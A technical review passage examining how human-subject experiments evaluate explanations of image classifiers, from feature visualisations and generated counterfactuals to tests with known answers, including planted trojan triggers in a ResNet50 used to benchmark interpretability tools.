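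Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 18 units of Inception V1. For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly excites the unit and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a plain square whose sides were 40% as long as the image's. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, participants couldn't find the answer by matching the overall scene to the reference images.

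Each of five groups had 50 participants whose answers passed the quality checks:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine visualisations | 67% |
| Nine photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |

The abstract gives 68% for visualisations, while the results section gives 67%. Both figures have a margin of error of 4 points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison. The group without reference images did significantly worse than each of the other four, which didn't differ significantly from one another. The visualisations helped a little, but no more than the photographs, which supposedly mix up the causes of a unit's response with things that merely appear alongside them.

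The 60% without any reference images shows that people can often guess the answer from the photograph itself. Covering a dog, for example, will usually matter more than covering the lawn behind it. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how well someone would do by following one of four simple rules:

- Choose the copy whose square is farther from the centre, since photographers tend to put the main object there.
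- Choose the copy in which the square hides less of the main object. Three of the researchers judged this by eye.
- Choose the copy in which the square hides an area with less contrast, such as blue sky.
- Choose the copy in which the square hides an area that attracts less attention, according to DeepGaze IIE, a program that predicts where people look.

The rules based on the main object and on contrast were each right 63% of the time, and the other two did worse. About a third of the photographs had no clear main object, so the researchers filled in those answers at random. The object rule's 63% is the average of the three researchers' separate scores. Their majority vote was right 70% of the time, higher than the average of any group of participants, though none of the three had used reference images to make these judgements.

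How much the visualisations appear to help depends on the baseline. Participants who saw them scored 17 points higher than guessing would, but 7 points higher than people who saw only the photograph. Trial by trial, the participants' choices agreed more with the DeepGaze rule than with any other rule for which Zimmermann and colleagues could calculate agreement. Some participants may have based their answers partly on what caught their own attention.

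This result doesn't show that the visualisations were wrong. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that excited the unit most, which came close to showing participants the answer, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Perhaps people find it hard to recognise a pattern from the reference images in a different photograph. The square may also be too large, since one that covers a dog's eyes will also cover much of its face. In some trials, the unit's activation differed so little between the two copies that even a good explanation might not have helped, and participants tended to do better when the difference was larger.

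Lack of effort or skill seems a less likely cause of the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the paid participants. But people who saw visualisations agreed relatively little with one another about which copy to choose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to photographs and so draw more consistent information from them. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, a few participants had called the visualisations exhausting to understand. A low score may therefore mean that the visualisation misrepresents the unit, or that it is accurate but people can't read it. The visualisation is equally unhelpful as an explanation in both cases, but the two problems would need different remedies.

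### Are larger networks easier to understand?

Inception V1 has only 6.8 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, because a network with more units may have less need to use one unit for several unrelated features. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like those of people, so they might rely on features people would recognise.

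Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the task of choosing between two photographs. They compared nine networks with up to 89 million parameters, some trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit.

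Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger networks or more training data. Participants who saw photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every network, and scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on Inception V1. Scores were lower with visualisations than with photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers did not test visualisations for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them.

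Among the visualisations, those from Inception V1 and from a network trained to resist adversarial examples helped participants most. The search finds fewer noisy patterns that excite a network trained this way, so its visualisations can be cleaner. Participants did significantly better with them than with visualisations from a network of the same design that had ordinary training. Photographs were still far more helpful.

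For the other networks, scores with visualisations tended to fall as the network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet rose. The fault might lie in the visualisations rather than the networks, because researchers had tuned the search largely on Inception V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two of the most important settings for each network but could not revisit all of them. Scores with photographs, which don't depend on these settings, didn't improve with scale either. But the largest network they compared was fairly small, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

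The query photographs were again the ones in ImageNet that excited the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, performance dropped dramatically. They therefore warn that the scores of about 80% make the units look much more understandable than they are. They also released all the participants' answers so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human participants.

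### Keeping careless participants out

Someone who clicks at random scores about 50% whatever the reference images are. If enough participants did this, any difference between visualisations and photographs would shrink or disappear. Borowski and colleagues checked for random clicking in the laboratory by inserting catch trials, in which one query image was an exact copy of a reference image. Participants missed only 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second.

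Online participants work unsupervised, so the experimenters need more checks. For the test with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues set five conditions before they collected any data. A participant had to

- get all four trials of a practice round right within five attempts,
- answer at least two of three easy catch trials correctly,
- choose each side of the screen at least once,
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions, and
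- take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes over the whole experiment.

The researchers paid everyone who finished but replaced those who failed a condition. In total, 323 people took part, and the results come from the 250 who passed. The minimum times were lower for the group without reference images, whose task was quicker.

The group without reference images did not have to pass a practice round, because there was no obvious right answer to practise on. The other four groups included only people who had completed a practice round without a mistake. This selection, and the practice itself, might explain part of their 7-point advantage. Neither can explain why visualisations did no better than photographs, since those groups had to meet the same conditions.

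The study of nine networks used similar checks. Participants had to get every practice trial right by the second attempt, and then faced five obvious catch trials among 40 real ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel kept recruiting until at least 63 people had passed the checks for each network. Results from such experiments come from attentive people who have shown they understand the task, and a typical user may do worse.

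### Newer methods and recognisable classes

Several methods are meant to produce clearer visualisations of modern networks without a learned generator. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs, which keeps fine-grained noise from building up. The search changes only how the waves line up.

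They tested MACO with covered photographs on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In a pilot with 42 people, they placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, and the control group, which saw no visualisations, was right 83% of the time. Borowski and colleagues' participants scored slightly lower with visualisations, even though their task, choosing between two photographs, looks easier. Scores from different experiments are therefore hardly comparable.

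The pilot was so easy because the units in this experiment stood for whole classes, such as broccoli or Nile crocodile, and the square that reduced the activation least was often on the background. Participants could see at once that it hid nothing important. Fel and colleagues therefore moved it onto an object of another class in the same photograph, or onto a different part of the same object. Zimmermann and colleagues' control group had scored only 60% with the original placement, presumably because units in the middle of a network often respond to textures or small details, which makes the main object a poorer guide to their activation.

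For the main experiment, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people and assigned each to one of four groups. One group saw no visualisations, one saw visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method, and two saw MACO images. In one of the MACO groups, a mask made the unimportant parts of the images transparent. Every participant judged 57 photographs, covering 19 classes in each of the three networks.

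Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. This rule is riskier than a catch trial, because a visualisation that systematically misled people would also produce such scores. But if that were the cause, these participants would have had to misread many different classes in the same way, so they more likely misunderstood the question.

The results for the remaining 174 are differences in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. To make them easier to read, the last column converts them using the example of a person who would be right 60% of the time without visualisations.

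| Visualisations | Gain in log-odds over the control group | Score of a person who would otherwise get 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' method | 0.26, not significant | 66% |
| MACO with the mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without the mask | 0.92 | 79% |

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand these networks. They also conclude that the older method does not, which is too strong. The other differences they report imply a gain of 0.26 for the older method. This is close to the gain in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, where a rise from 60% to 67% corresponds to about 0.30. Both experiments are compatible with the same small benefit, although it was statistically significant only in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment.

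MACO's advantage over the older method was significant with and without the mask, and is the clearest improvement that any of these experiments found from changing how the visualisations are made. It is less clear what the participants learned from the images. Someone who recognises a crocodile in the visualisation only has to choose the copy in which the crocodile is easier to see. The word "crocodile" might have helped just as much, but no group saw the class names. No group saw photographs either, so the experiment can't show whether MACO overcomes the disadvantage that Borowski and colleagues found. Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

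The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) aim to make visualisations of such networks more understandable by basing them on real photographs. Instead of maximising the unit's activation, their search adjusts the image until activations in earlier layers have nearly the same distribution as they do for a set of photographs. These are random members of the class if the unit represents a class, and otherwise small patches of photographs that activate the unit strongly.

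This could easily bring in irrelevant features. If most of the photographs for a unit that responds to birds' beaks show grass, the search will reproduce the activations that grass causes. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. They report that their images did better than those of earlier methods, including MACO, in a user study and on several automatic measures. But images built to resemble photographs also need to do better than the photographs themselves, because otherwise people could look at the photographs instead.

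## What people are asked about generated counterfactuals

In the experiments on feature visualisations, the right answers depended on the network, but researchers who show people counterfactuals have often asked questions whose answers don't depend on the classifier.

| Question for the participant | What settles whether the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Does the edited image look real? | Nothing, since it is an opinion |
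| Which of two edited images is better? | Nothing, since it is an opinion |
| Which class does the image show? | Agreement with other people |
| What did the edit change? | The generator's settings, or agreement with other people |
| What will the classifier decide about a new image? | The classifier |

People can answer the first four questions favourably even if the edit misrepresents what the classifier uses.

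### Ratings and preferences

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) asked people for ratings and a preference. Their method uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. An AI model first writes a caption for a photograph, and the method finds settings that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph from that caption. It then replaces the class name in the caption, changing "a dog at the beach" to "a cat at the beach", for example. Finally, it adjusts the settings to raise the classifier's confidence in the new class while penalizing changes outside the main object.

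The user study compared these edits with those of an earlier diffusion method, which uses a second, robust classifier. Augustin and colleagues drew 30 pairs of original image and target class at random from more than 3,000. They left out cases where either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8. Thirty unpaid volunteers, who had not seen the images before, each judged between 1 and 30 pairs. For each pair, they saw the original, four training photographs of the target class, and the two edits in random order.

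| Question | DiG-IN | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image realistic? | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| Does it show meaningful features of the target class? | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| Does it change mainly the class object? | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| Which is better? | 59.5% | 18.1% |

In the remaining 22.5% of cases, the volunteers rated the two edits as equally good.

The differences are large, so it seems safe to conclude that people like the newer images more. The percentages are less precise than they look, because a volunteer who judged all 30 pairs counts far more than one who judged a single pair. Removing the failures makes the comparison of image quality fairer, but the study then doesn't measure how often a user would get a working counterfactual.

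The main limitation is that none of the questions was about the classifier, and adding volunteers would not change that. Stable Diffusion has learned what cats look like, so an edit may show meaningful features of a cat simply because the new caption contains the word "cat". The classifier does have some influence, since the results sometimes differed considerably when Augustin and colleagues edited the same photographs for four classifiers. But the volunteers compared each edit with photographs of the target class, so they could judge only whether it resembled that class.

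Some faithful edits would get low ratings. Augustin and colleagues found, and confirmed with real photographs, that a classifier based on CLIP, a network that matches images to text, labels a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon". For a photograph of a metal spoon on a plastic table, the most faithful counterfactual might therefore turn the table into wood and leave the spoon unchanged. Volunteers would presumably say that the edited image lacks the features of a wooden spoon and that the wrong part was changed.

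A counterfactual can also score well on the third question while leaving out a feature the network uses. In a separate experiment on another network, Augustin and colleagues protected the animal and let the background change. Raising the activation of a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab" added sand to the picture, and lowering it removed the sand. The network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically, although the crab hardly changed. A counterfactual that kept the background fixed could not show that this network uses sand, but it would score well for changing mainly the class object.

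### Asking which class an image shows

Software testers also generate inputs that change a classifier's decision, but they want the true class to stay the same, so that the new decision is an error. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders for generating such inputs. Variational autoencoders learn to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them.

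Their search starts from a code whose image the classifier labels correctly. It makes 25 randomly altered copies of the code, keeps those that bring the classifier closest to a different decision, then recombines and alters them again. The search stops at the first image that gets a different label, or after 250 rounds. This resembles a search for a counterfactual with no particular target class.

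People have to judge whether such an image still shows its original class. Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 participants through an online crowdsourcing service. Two participants judged each image, either choosing the class they saw or saying that the image was not, for example, a handwritten digit. An image counted as valid if both assigned it to a class. The researchers used only answers from participants who passed an attention check.

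The table shows results for diffusion models at the larger of two settings for the size of the random alterations. The search started from 100 images per task, excluding those the classifier initially got wrong.

| Task | Images that changed the decision | Valid according to both people | Valid and still in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
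| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

With this setting, the three kinds of generator together produced 1,104 images that changed the classifier's decision. People accepted 687 of these images as valid, and 363, about a third of the 1,104, had kept their class. Counting every changed decision as an error would greatly exaggerate how often the classifiers were wrong.

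Diffusion models did best on the small photographs, where 37 of their images kept the original class, compared with 5 from the GAN. The difference is 32 images, which Maryam and colleagues mistakenly describe as 32 times more. On handwritten digits the GAN did better, with 42 images to the diffusion model's 12. The diffusion model was originally a colour picture generator, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

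Two judges per image is not many, especially since people could easily disagree about these images. The search stops as soon as the decision changes, so it may return a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Maryam and colleagues did not count an image as valid if the judges disagreed about its validity, but they still calculated their percentages out of all the images that changed the decision.

If people still see a pizza after the edit, the classifier has reacted to something they consider irrelevant to being a pizza, and the edit may be close to an adversarial example. If they also see a new class, the classifier's change of decision at least looks reasonable. Neither answer identifies the feature that changed the decision.

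### How StylEx finds attributes

People can only describe that feature if they can tell what the edit changed, which is hard when the edit changes many things at once. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) criticizes several earlier methods for this, including the one introduced in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla and colleagues, 2019). The 2021 paper's own method, StylEx, changes one attribute at a time, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

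StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator converts a code into a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, and then generates an image from them. Earlier research had found that one coordinate often controls one visible attribute. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained only on images, so it may not learn to reproduce the details a particular classifier uses. Lang and colleagues therefore train a new generator for each classifier, along with an encoder that turns an image x into a code E(x). The generator then produces a reconstruction, x′, from this code.

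The classifier C enters the training in two places. The generator receives the classifier's output C(x) together with the code, so the style coordinates can depend directly on that output. The classifier also contributes the last of the four terms that training minimises:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the usual GAN term, which favours realistic images.
- L_reg is a regulariser from StyleGAN2.
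- L_rec measures how far the reconstruction differs from the original, in its pixels, its general appearance and its code.
- L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x′) and C(x). It is zero when the classifier gives both images the same class probabilities, and it grows as they differ.

If the generator leaves out a spot on the retina that makes the classifier report a disease, the classifier's output changes and L_cls rises. When Lang and colleagues trained a generator on retinal images without the classifier, it drew only healthy retinas. In principle, though, the generator could leave out the spot and still keep L_cls low by adding an invisible pattern that has the same effect on the classifier. This is a good reason to check that people can see the attributes.

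A procedure called AttFind then selects the coordinates. To explain a class such as "dog", it starts with images that the classifier does not label as dogs:

1. Change each coordinate of each image, once upwards and once downwards, and record how much the classifier's score for "dog" changes.
2. Average the changes over all the images, and discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
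3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images for which this change alone raised the score by more than a set threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list of attributes is long enough.

For a single image, StylEx can show one by one the attributes with the largest effects. It can also combine them, adding the next most influential each time, until the decision changes.

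AttFind returns numbered coordinates without names. On the project's web page, Lang and colleagues describe how a user can move a coordinate up and down and infer its meaning from the resulting images.

### Whether people can see what changed

Lang and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, participants saw four short animations, each showing the effect of one coordinate on one image. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it. The researchers used the six coordinates that AttFind ranked highest. Participants picked correctly 96% of the time for a classifier of perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 92% for healthy and sick leaves, and 93% for cats and dogs.

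In the second test, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word. For example, everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier.

The paper's main text doesn't give the number of participants, which matters because a few people will agree on a word more easily than many. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated both tests with 30 people each. They used the original trained weights because retraining StylEx was too expensive, so their results mainly show whether new participants would see the same changes. In the matching task, participants were right 94% of the time for gender and 97.8% for age, close to the original figures.

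People agreed less in their descriptions. The share who used the most common word for an attribute ranged from 93% for "mustache" down to 30% for "tooth". Van de Geijn and colleagues write that most people used the same word for every attribute except skin colour, for which the most common word, "bright", reached 37%. By their own figures, teeth are a second exception. A shared word can also be vague. For one attribute, 77% of people wrote "eye" but only 47% mentioned colour, so some may have noticed where the image changed without agreeing on how.

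The descriptions covered only faces, cats and dogs, which Lang and colleagues chose because lay people know them well and would be more likely to describe them in similar words. Explanations are more useful where people do not already know what to look for, as in retinal scans, but neither user study included any.

### Recognising a change that the classifier barely uses

Lang and colleagues also measured how often changing up to ten of the top attributes altered the classifier's decision, using 1,000 random images. Their baseline for both this measure and the matching task was a method by Wu and colleagues, which was not designed to explain classifiers. It selects the coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 that differ most in value between labelled groups of images, such as healthy and sick leaves.

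| Classifier | Baseline: matches recognised | Baseline: decisions changed | StylEx: matches recognised | StylEx: decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 14.3% | 96% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 16.9% | 98% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91% | 14.6% | 92% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65% | 1.0% | 93% | 25.0% |

For the leaves, changing StylEx's attributes altered the decision for 91.2% of the images, compared with only 14.6% for the baseline's. But people recognised both methods' attributes about equally well, so the user study alone would have made the two explanations look equally good.

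Like Haufe and colleagues' patterns, the baseline's coordinates show how the two groups differ in the data, but not which of those differences the classifier uses. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, because the matching task used six attributes and the other test used up to ten. An attribute can also shift the classifier's probabilities without changing its decision. For cats and dogs, StylEx needed 40 attributes to change 94% of the decisions, so each recognisable attribute may contribute only a little.

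Agreement among participants can't show whether an edit includes a change that is irrelevant to the classifier, because participants see that change in the picture too. If an edit for the redness-only classifier also made a fruit rounder, a hundred people could all correctly write "rounder", but their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the classifier uses roundness.

Lang and colleagues measured the effect on the decision, which is an improvement because if changing a coordinate alters the decision, the classifier must respond to something in the edit. But that might not be what people name. Older people wear glasses more often, so a coordinate that adds glasses might also add faint wrinkles. Participants asked to name only the most prominent change would write "glasses", even if the classifier responded mainly to the wrinkles. One could check by editing only the glasses in a photograph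 and running the classifier on it again.

Supporters of these studies can reasonably defend testing recognition, since an explanation has to be readable before it can help anyone. An adversarial example changes the decision very effectively, but a person looking at it learns nothing. Lang and colleagues accordingly require attributes to be recognisable, to be distinct and to affect the classifier. People may be able to recognise an attribute without agreeing on its name, however. In the replication, participants matched the age classifier's attributes almost perfectly. These included skin pigmentation, even though people had trouble agreeing on a word for a change in skin colour.

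### Predicting the classifier's next decision

The most direct test of a counterfactual is to show people several edits and then ask how the classifier will label new images. Neither Lang and colleagues nor Augustin and colleagues gave their participants this task. People can often do it without an explanation. The classifiers that StylEx explains are right at least 95% of the time, so a participant who can tell cats from dogs could predict about 95% of the decisions by naming the animal. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers would need a control group that sees no explanations and enough images that the classifier gets wrong.

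They would also need images in which the features from the edit come apart. Suppose again that redness and roundness have a correlation of 0.8 and that the edit makes the fruit redder by 1 and rounder by 0.8. A participant who takes this at face value might judge new fruits by redness plus 0.8 times roundness. If both features follow a Gaussian distribution, this participant's expected scores for choosing which of two fruits the classifier scores higher are as follows:

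| The two fruits | Correct |
|---|---|
| Picked at random | 91% |
| The redder fruit is the less round one | 56% |

The participant gives considerable weight to a feature the classifier ignores, yet does very well on random pairs. Only the second kind of pair exposes the mistake, and about a fifth of random pairs are of that kind. A generator trained on the same fruit may rarely produce such pairs, so researchers would have to look for them among real photographs or make them by hand.

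Photographs would also provide a simple baseline. Lang and colleagues argue, fairly, that a single arbitrary picture of a dog is useless as a counterfactual for a cat, because it changes almost everything at once. A row of photographs sorted by the classifier's score might still help people more than generated edits, as photographs did in Borowski and colleagues' experiments on units. The DiG-IN volunteers saw photographs of the target class only for reference, and the StylEx studies compared one set of generated edits with another, so these studies don't show whether people learn more from edits than from photographs.

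## Tests in which the right answer is known

The picture of a round red apple was easy to fault because the supermarket's classifier was defined as using only colour. Researchers who knew as much about a real classifier could mark an explanation right or wrong, regardless of how it looked to people. They can get close to this in two ways. If a program draws the images, they can change one attribute, leave the rest alone and see how the classifier's output changes. Or they can give an ordinary network an extra association, for instance between forks and cicadas, and check whether an explanation reveals it.

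### Measuring the effect of a concept

Researchers who design the training images still don't know which features the classifier will use. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one set of images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, so colour alone would have given the right answer 90% of the time. The network learned to ignore colour anyway, and recolouring a bar didn't change its prediction. TCAV, an older explanation method that relies on correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0.

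Goyal and colleagues therefore define the right answer by an intervention. The causal effect of a concept C on a classifier f is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image and E is an average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the image and keeps everything else the same. Comparing images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't would give a different number, because the two groups may also differ in other ways.

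For bars drawn by a program, this effect is easy to calculate exactly. For photographs, someone has to generate the changed images, so Goyal and colleagues tested how well a generator does on images for which they knew the true effect. They used a variational autoencoder that takes the class and the concept as inputs separate from the code, and they estimated the effect in two ways. In the first, the generator turns the same random code into two images, one with the concept and one without, and the researchers compare the classifier's outputs. In the second, the autoencoder encodes a real image and generates a version with the concept reversed, much as a counterfactual explanation would.

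The table shows some of the results. The scenes are photographs of bathrooms and showers, with an object pasted in at a fixed place.

| Images and concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from edited images | Difference without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, red colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
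| Bars, red colour | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Estimates from the generated pairs were within about 0.06 of the true effect in every setting. This is encouraging because the autoencoder was trained on the same biased images as the classifier and could have reproduced the bias.

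The estimates from edited images were much less accurate. They missed about half of the effect in the most biased sets and nearly all of it in one, where a user would have concluded that the classifier hardly used colour. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. The code of a real image may still carry traces of its colour, in which case reversing the concept would change the picture only partly. On a third set of images, coloured handwritten digits, both estimates were accurate to within 0.005, so the problem doesn't always arise.

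Goyal and colleagues also used the method to estimate how blonde hair affects a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as men or women. Nobody knows the true effect, so they compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, a GAN that edits faces. The two agreed well. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the two estimates were 0.51 and 0.52. But this is weaker evidence than agreement with a known effect, because both generators might make the same error. If blonde hair often goes with make-up in the photographs, for example, both might add make-up when they make hair blonde.

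For such cases, Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on the classifier, and on the digits the effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. Changing a label that they had assigned at random should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. They warn that passing both checks doesn't prove an estimate right. The second check seems especially lenient, since the errors to worry about come from features that occur together, and a random label isn't correlated with any feature.

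The method also needs someone to name the concept and label the images for it. It can therefore test a suspicion about a classifier, but it can't reveal a feature that nobody had thought of.

### The artificial animals of Two4Two

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether people can tell from counterfactuals what a classifier relies on. They also included ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score as a baseline, which the StylEx and DiG-IN studies did not.

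Their program, Two4Two, draws two kinds of artificial animal, called Peeky and Stretchy. Participants have never seen these animals, so they can't answer from general knowledge, as they could with cats and dogs. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always in the same extended position. The other pair moves along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. When this pair is in a narrow range in between, the two animals are equally likely.

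Sixt and colleagues then made two other attributes depend on the kind of animal:

- Colour runs from blue to red. Where the legs give no clue, Peekies are more often blue and Stretchies more often red. For animals with clearer leg positions, this difference gradually disappears.
- The blocks range from cubes to spheres. Clear Peekies mostly have cube-like blocks and clear Stretchies mostly have round ones, but where the legs give no clue, the shape gives none either.

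The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the kind of animal. A classifier can gain accuracy by using the animal's colour, but not by using its shape, which provides no information beyond what the legs provide.

Sixt and colleagues trained a classifier that was right 96.7% of the time. To find out which attributes it used, they changed one attribute of an image at a time and counted how often the prediction flipped. They also fitted a straight line relating the change in the attribute to the change in the logit, the score from which the classifier calculates its probability. R² is the share of the variation in the logit change that the line accounts for. It is near 1 if the attribute changes the score consistently in one direction, and near 0 if the direction varies from image to image.

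| Attribute changed | Predictions that flip | R² | Right answer in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 | Relevant |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 | Relevant |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 | Relevant |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.00 | Irrelevant |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.01 | Irrelevant |

The researchers had complete control over the images but still had to decide what counts as relevant. Changing the animal's posture flips almost as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks, but in no consistent direction, so they counted posture as irrelevant. That makes sense for someone looking for biases, but a participant who called posture relevant wasn't plainly wrong.

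### Counterfactuals from a network that runs backwards

The classifier in this study is an invertible network, which means that it can also run in reverse. In the forward direction, a function φ turns an image x into a list of features, z = φ(x), and the score is a weighted sum of these features, f(x) = wᵀz + b. To make a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues add a multiple α of the weights to the features and run the network backwards:

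x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The new image's score is higher by exactly αwᵀw. The method needs no search or separate generator, but it still has a prior, because Sixt and colleagues trained the network both to classify images and to produce realistic ones when run in reverse.

The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees and assigned 80 to each of three groups. The first group saw the baseline, a grid of 50 ordinary images whose five columns ran from animals the classifier was very certain were Peekies to animals it was very certain were Stretchies. The second group saw a grid of the same size in which each row showed one animal changing gradually as its score changed. The third saw images in which a concept-based method had highlighted regions. Everyone watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then decided whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.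 Two annotators also read the participants' written reasons. The researchers excluded 48 people who had copied and pasted their answers or seriously misunderstood the task, which left 192.

| Attribute | Correct with the sorted grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with highlighted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
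| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). The result may also slightly overstate how well the counterfactuals did, because the researchers excluded 18 people from that group and only 9 from the grid group. If the counterfactuals caused some of the misunderstandings, excluding those people would have raised the group's score.

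The results for single attributes are more informative, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons. Counterfactuals helped significantly with the legs and the colour. Many people who saw the grid expected every image to fit a rule, so they concluded from a few blue Stretchies that colour didn't matter. A counterfactual avoids this problem by showing the same animal becoming bluer as the classifier's confidence that it is a Peeky rises.

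On the background, participants did significantly worse with the counterfactuals than with the grid. The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, although the classifier doesn't use it in any consistent way. Of the participants who saw counterfactuals, 21 wrote that they had noticed the change, and 12 of these concluded that the background was relevant. The researchers knew the right answer, which is the only reason they could tell that this added change had misled people.

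To measure such changes, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to predict each attribute from an image. On scales from 0 to 1, the counterfactuals changed the legs by 0.66 on average, the shape by 0.62, the colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. They take this as support for the method, since the relevant attributes changed most. But the amounts don't match how much each attribute matters to the classifier. Shape changed nearly as much as the legs and more than colour, yet changing it flips only about a tenth as many predictions as changing the legs and about half as many as changing the colour.

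Cube-like blocks appear with inward legs in most of the images, so an edit that follows the data will change both. Participants who correctly rated all three attributes as relevant may therefore have believed that shape matters almost as much as the legs. The study couldn't detect that error because it only let them rate each attribute as relevant or irrelevant.

### Planted associations in an ImageNet network

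Two4Two has two classes and very simple images. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested explanations of ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. They gave it 12 extra associations, known as trojans, each of which links a trigger to a class that has nothing to do with it. There were four triggers of each kind:

- A patch is a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of the photographs.
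- A style changes the texture of the whole photograph, for example to that of jaguar fur. The styles worked on 82% to 100%.
- A natural feature is an object that really is in the photograph, such as a fork, which makes the network answer "cicada". These triggers worked on 31% to 43%.

Generated inputs ought to be useful for this task. Real photographs were the better guide in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, but they can't reveal a trigger that none of them contains.

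Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which maximised either the unit for the class or internal units that strongly affect it, each with two different priors. One prior builds the image from waves, and the other, CPPN, uses a small network that turns pixel positions into colours and is not trained on photographs. Two more methods, TABOR and adversarial patches, search directly for the pixels of a patch that changes the network's output when pasted into other photographs. The seventh searches for such a patch among images generated by a GAN.

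The researchers added two methods of their own. One retrains the GAN to produce many effective patches. The other, SNAFUE, starts from GAN-generated patches and searches about 265,000 natural images for ones that produce a similar response in the network.

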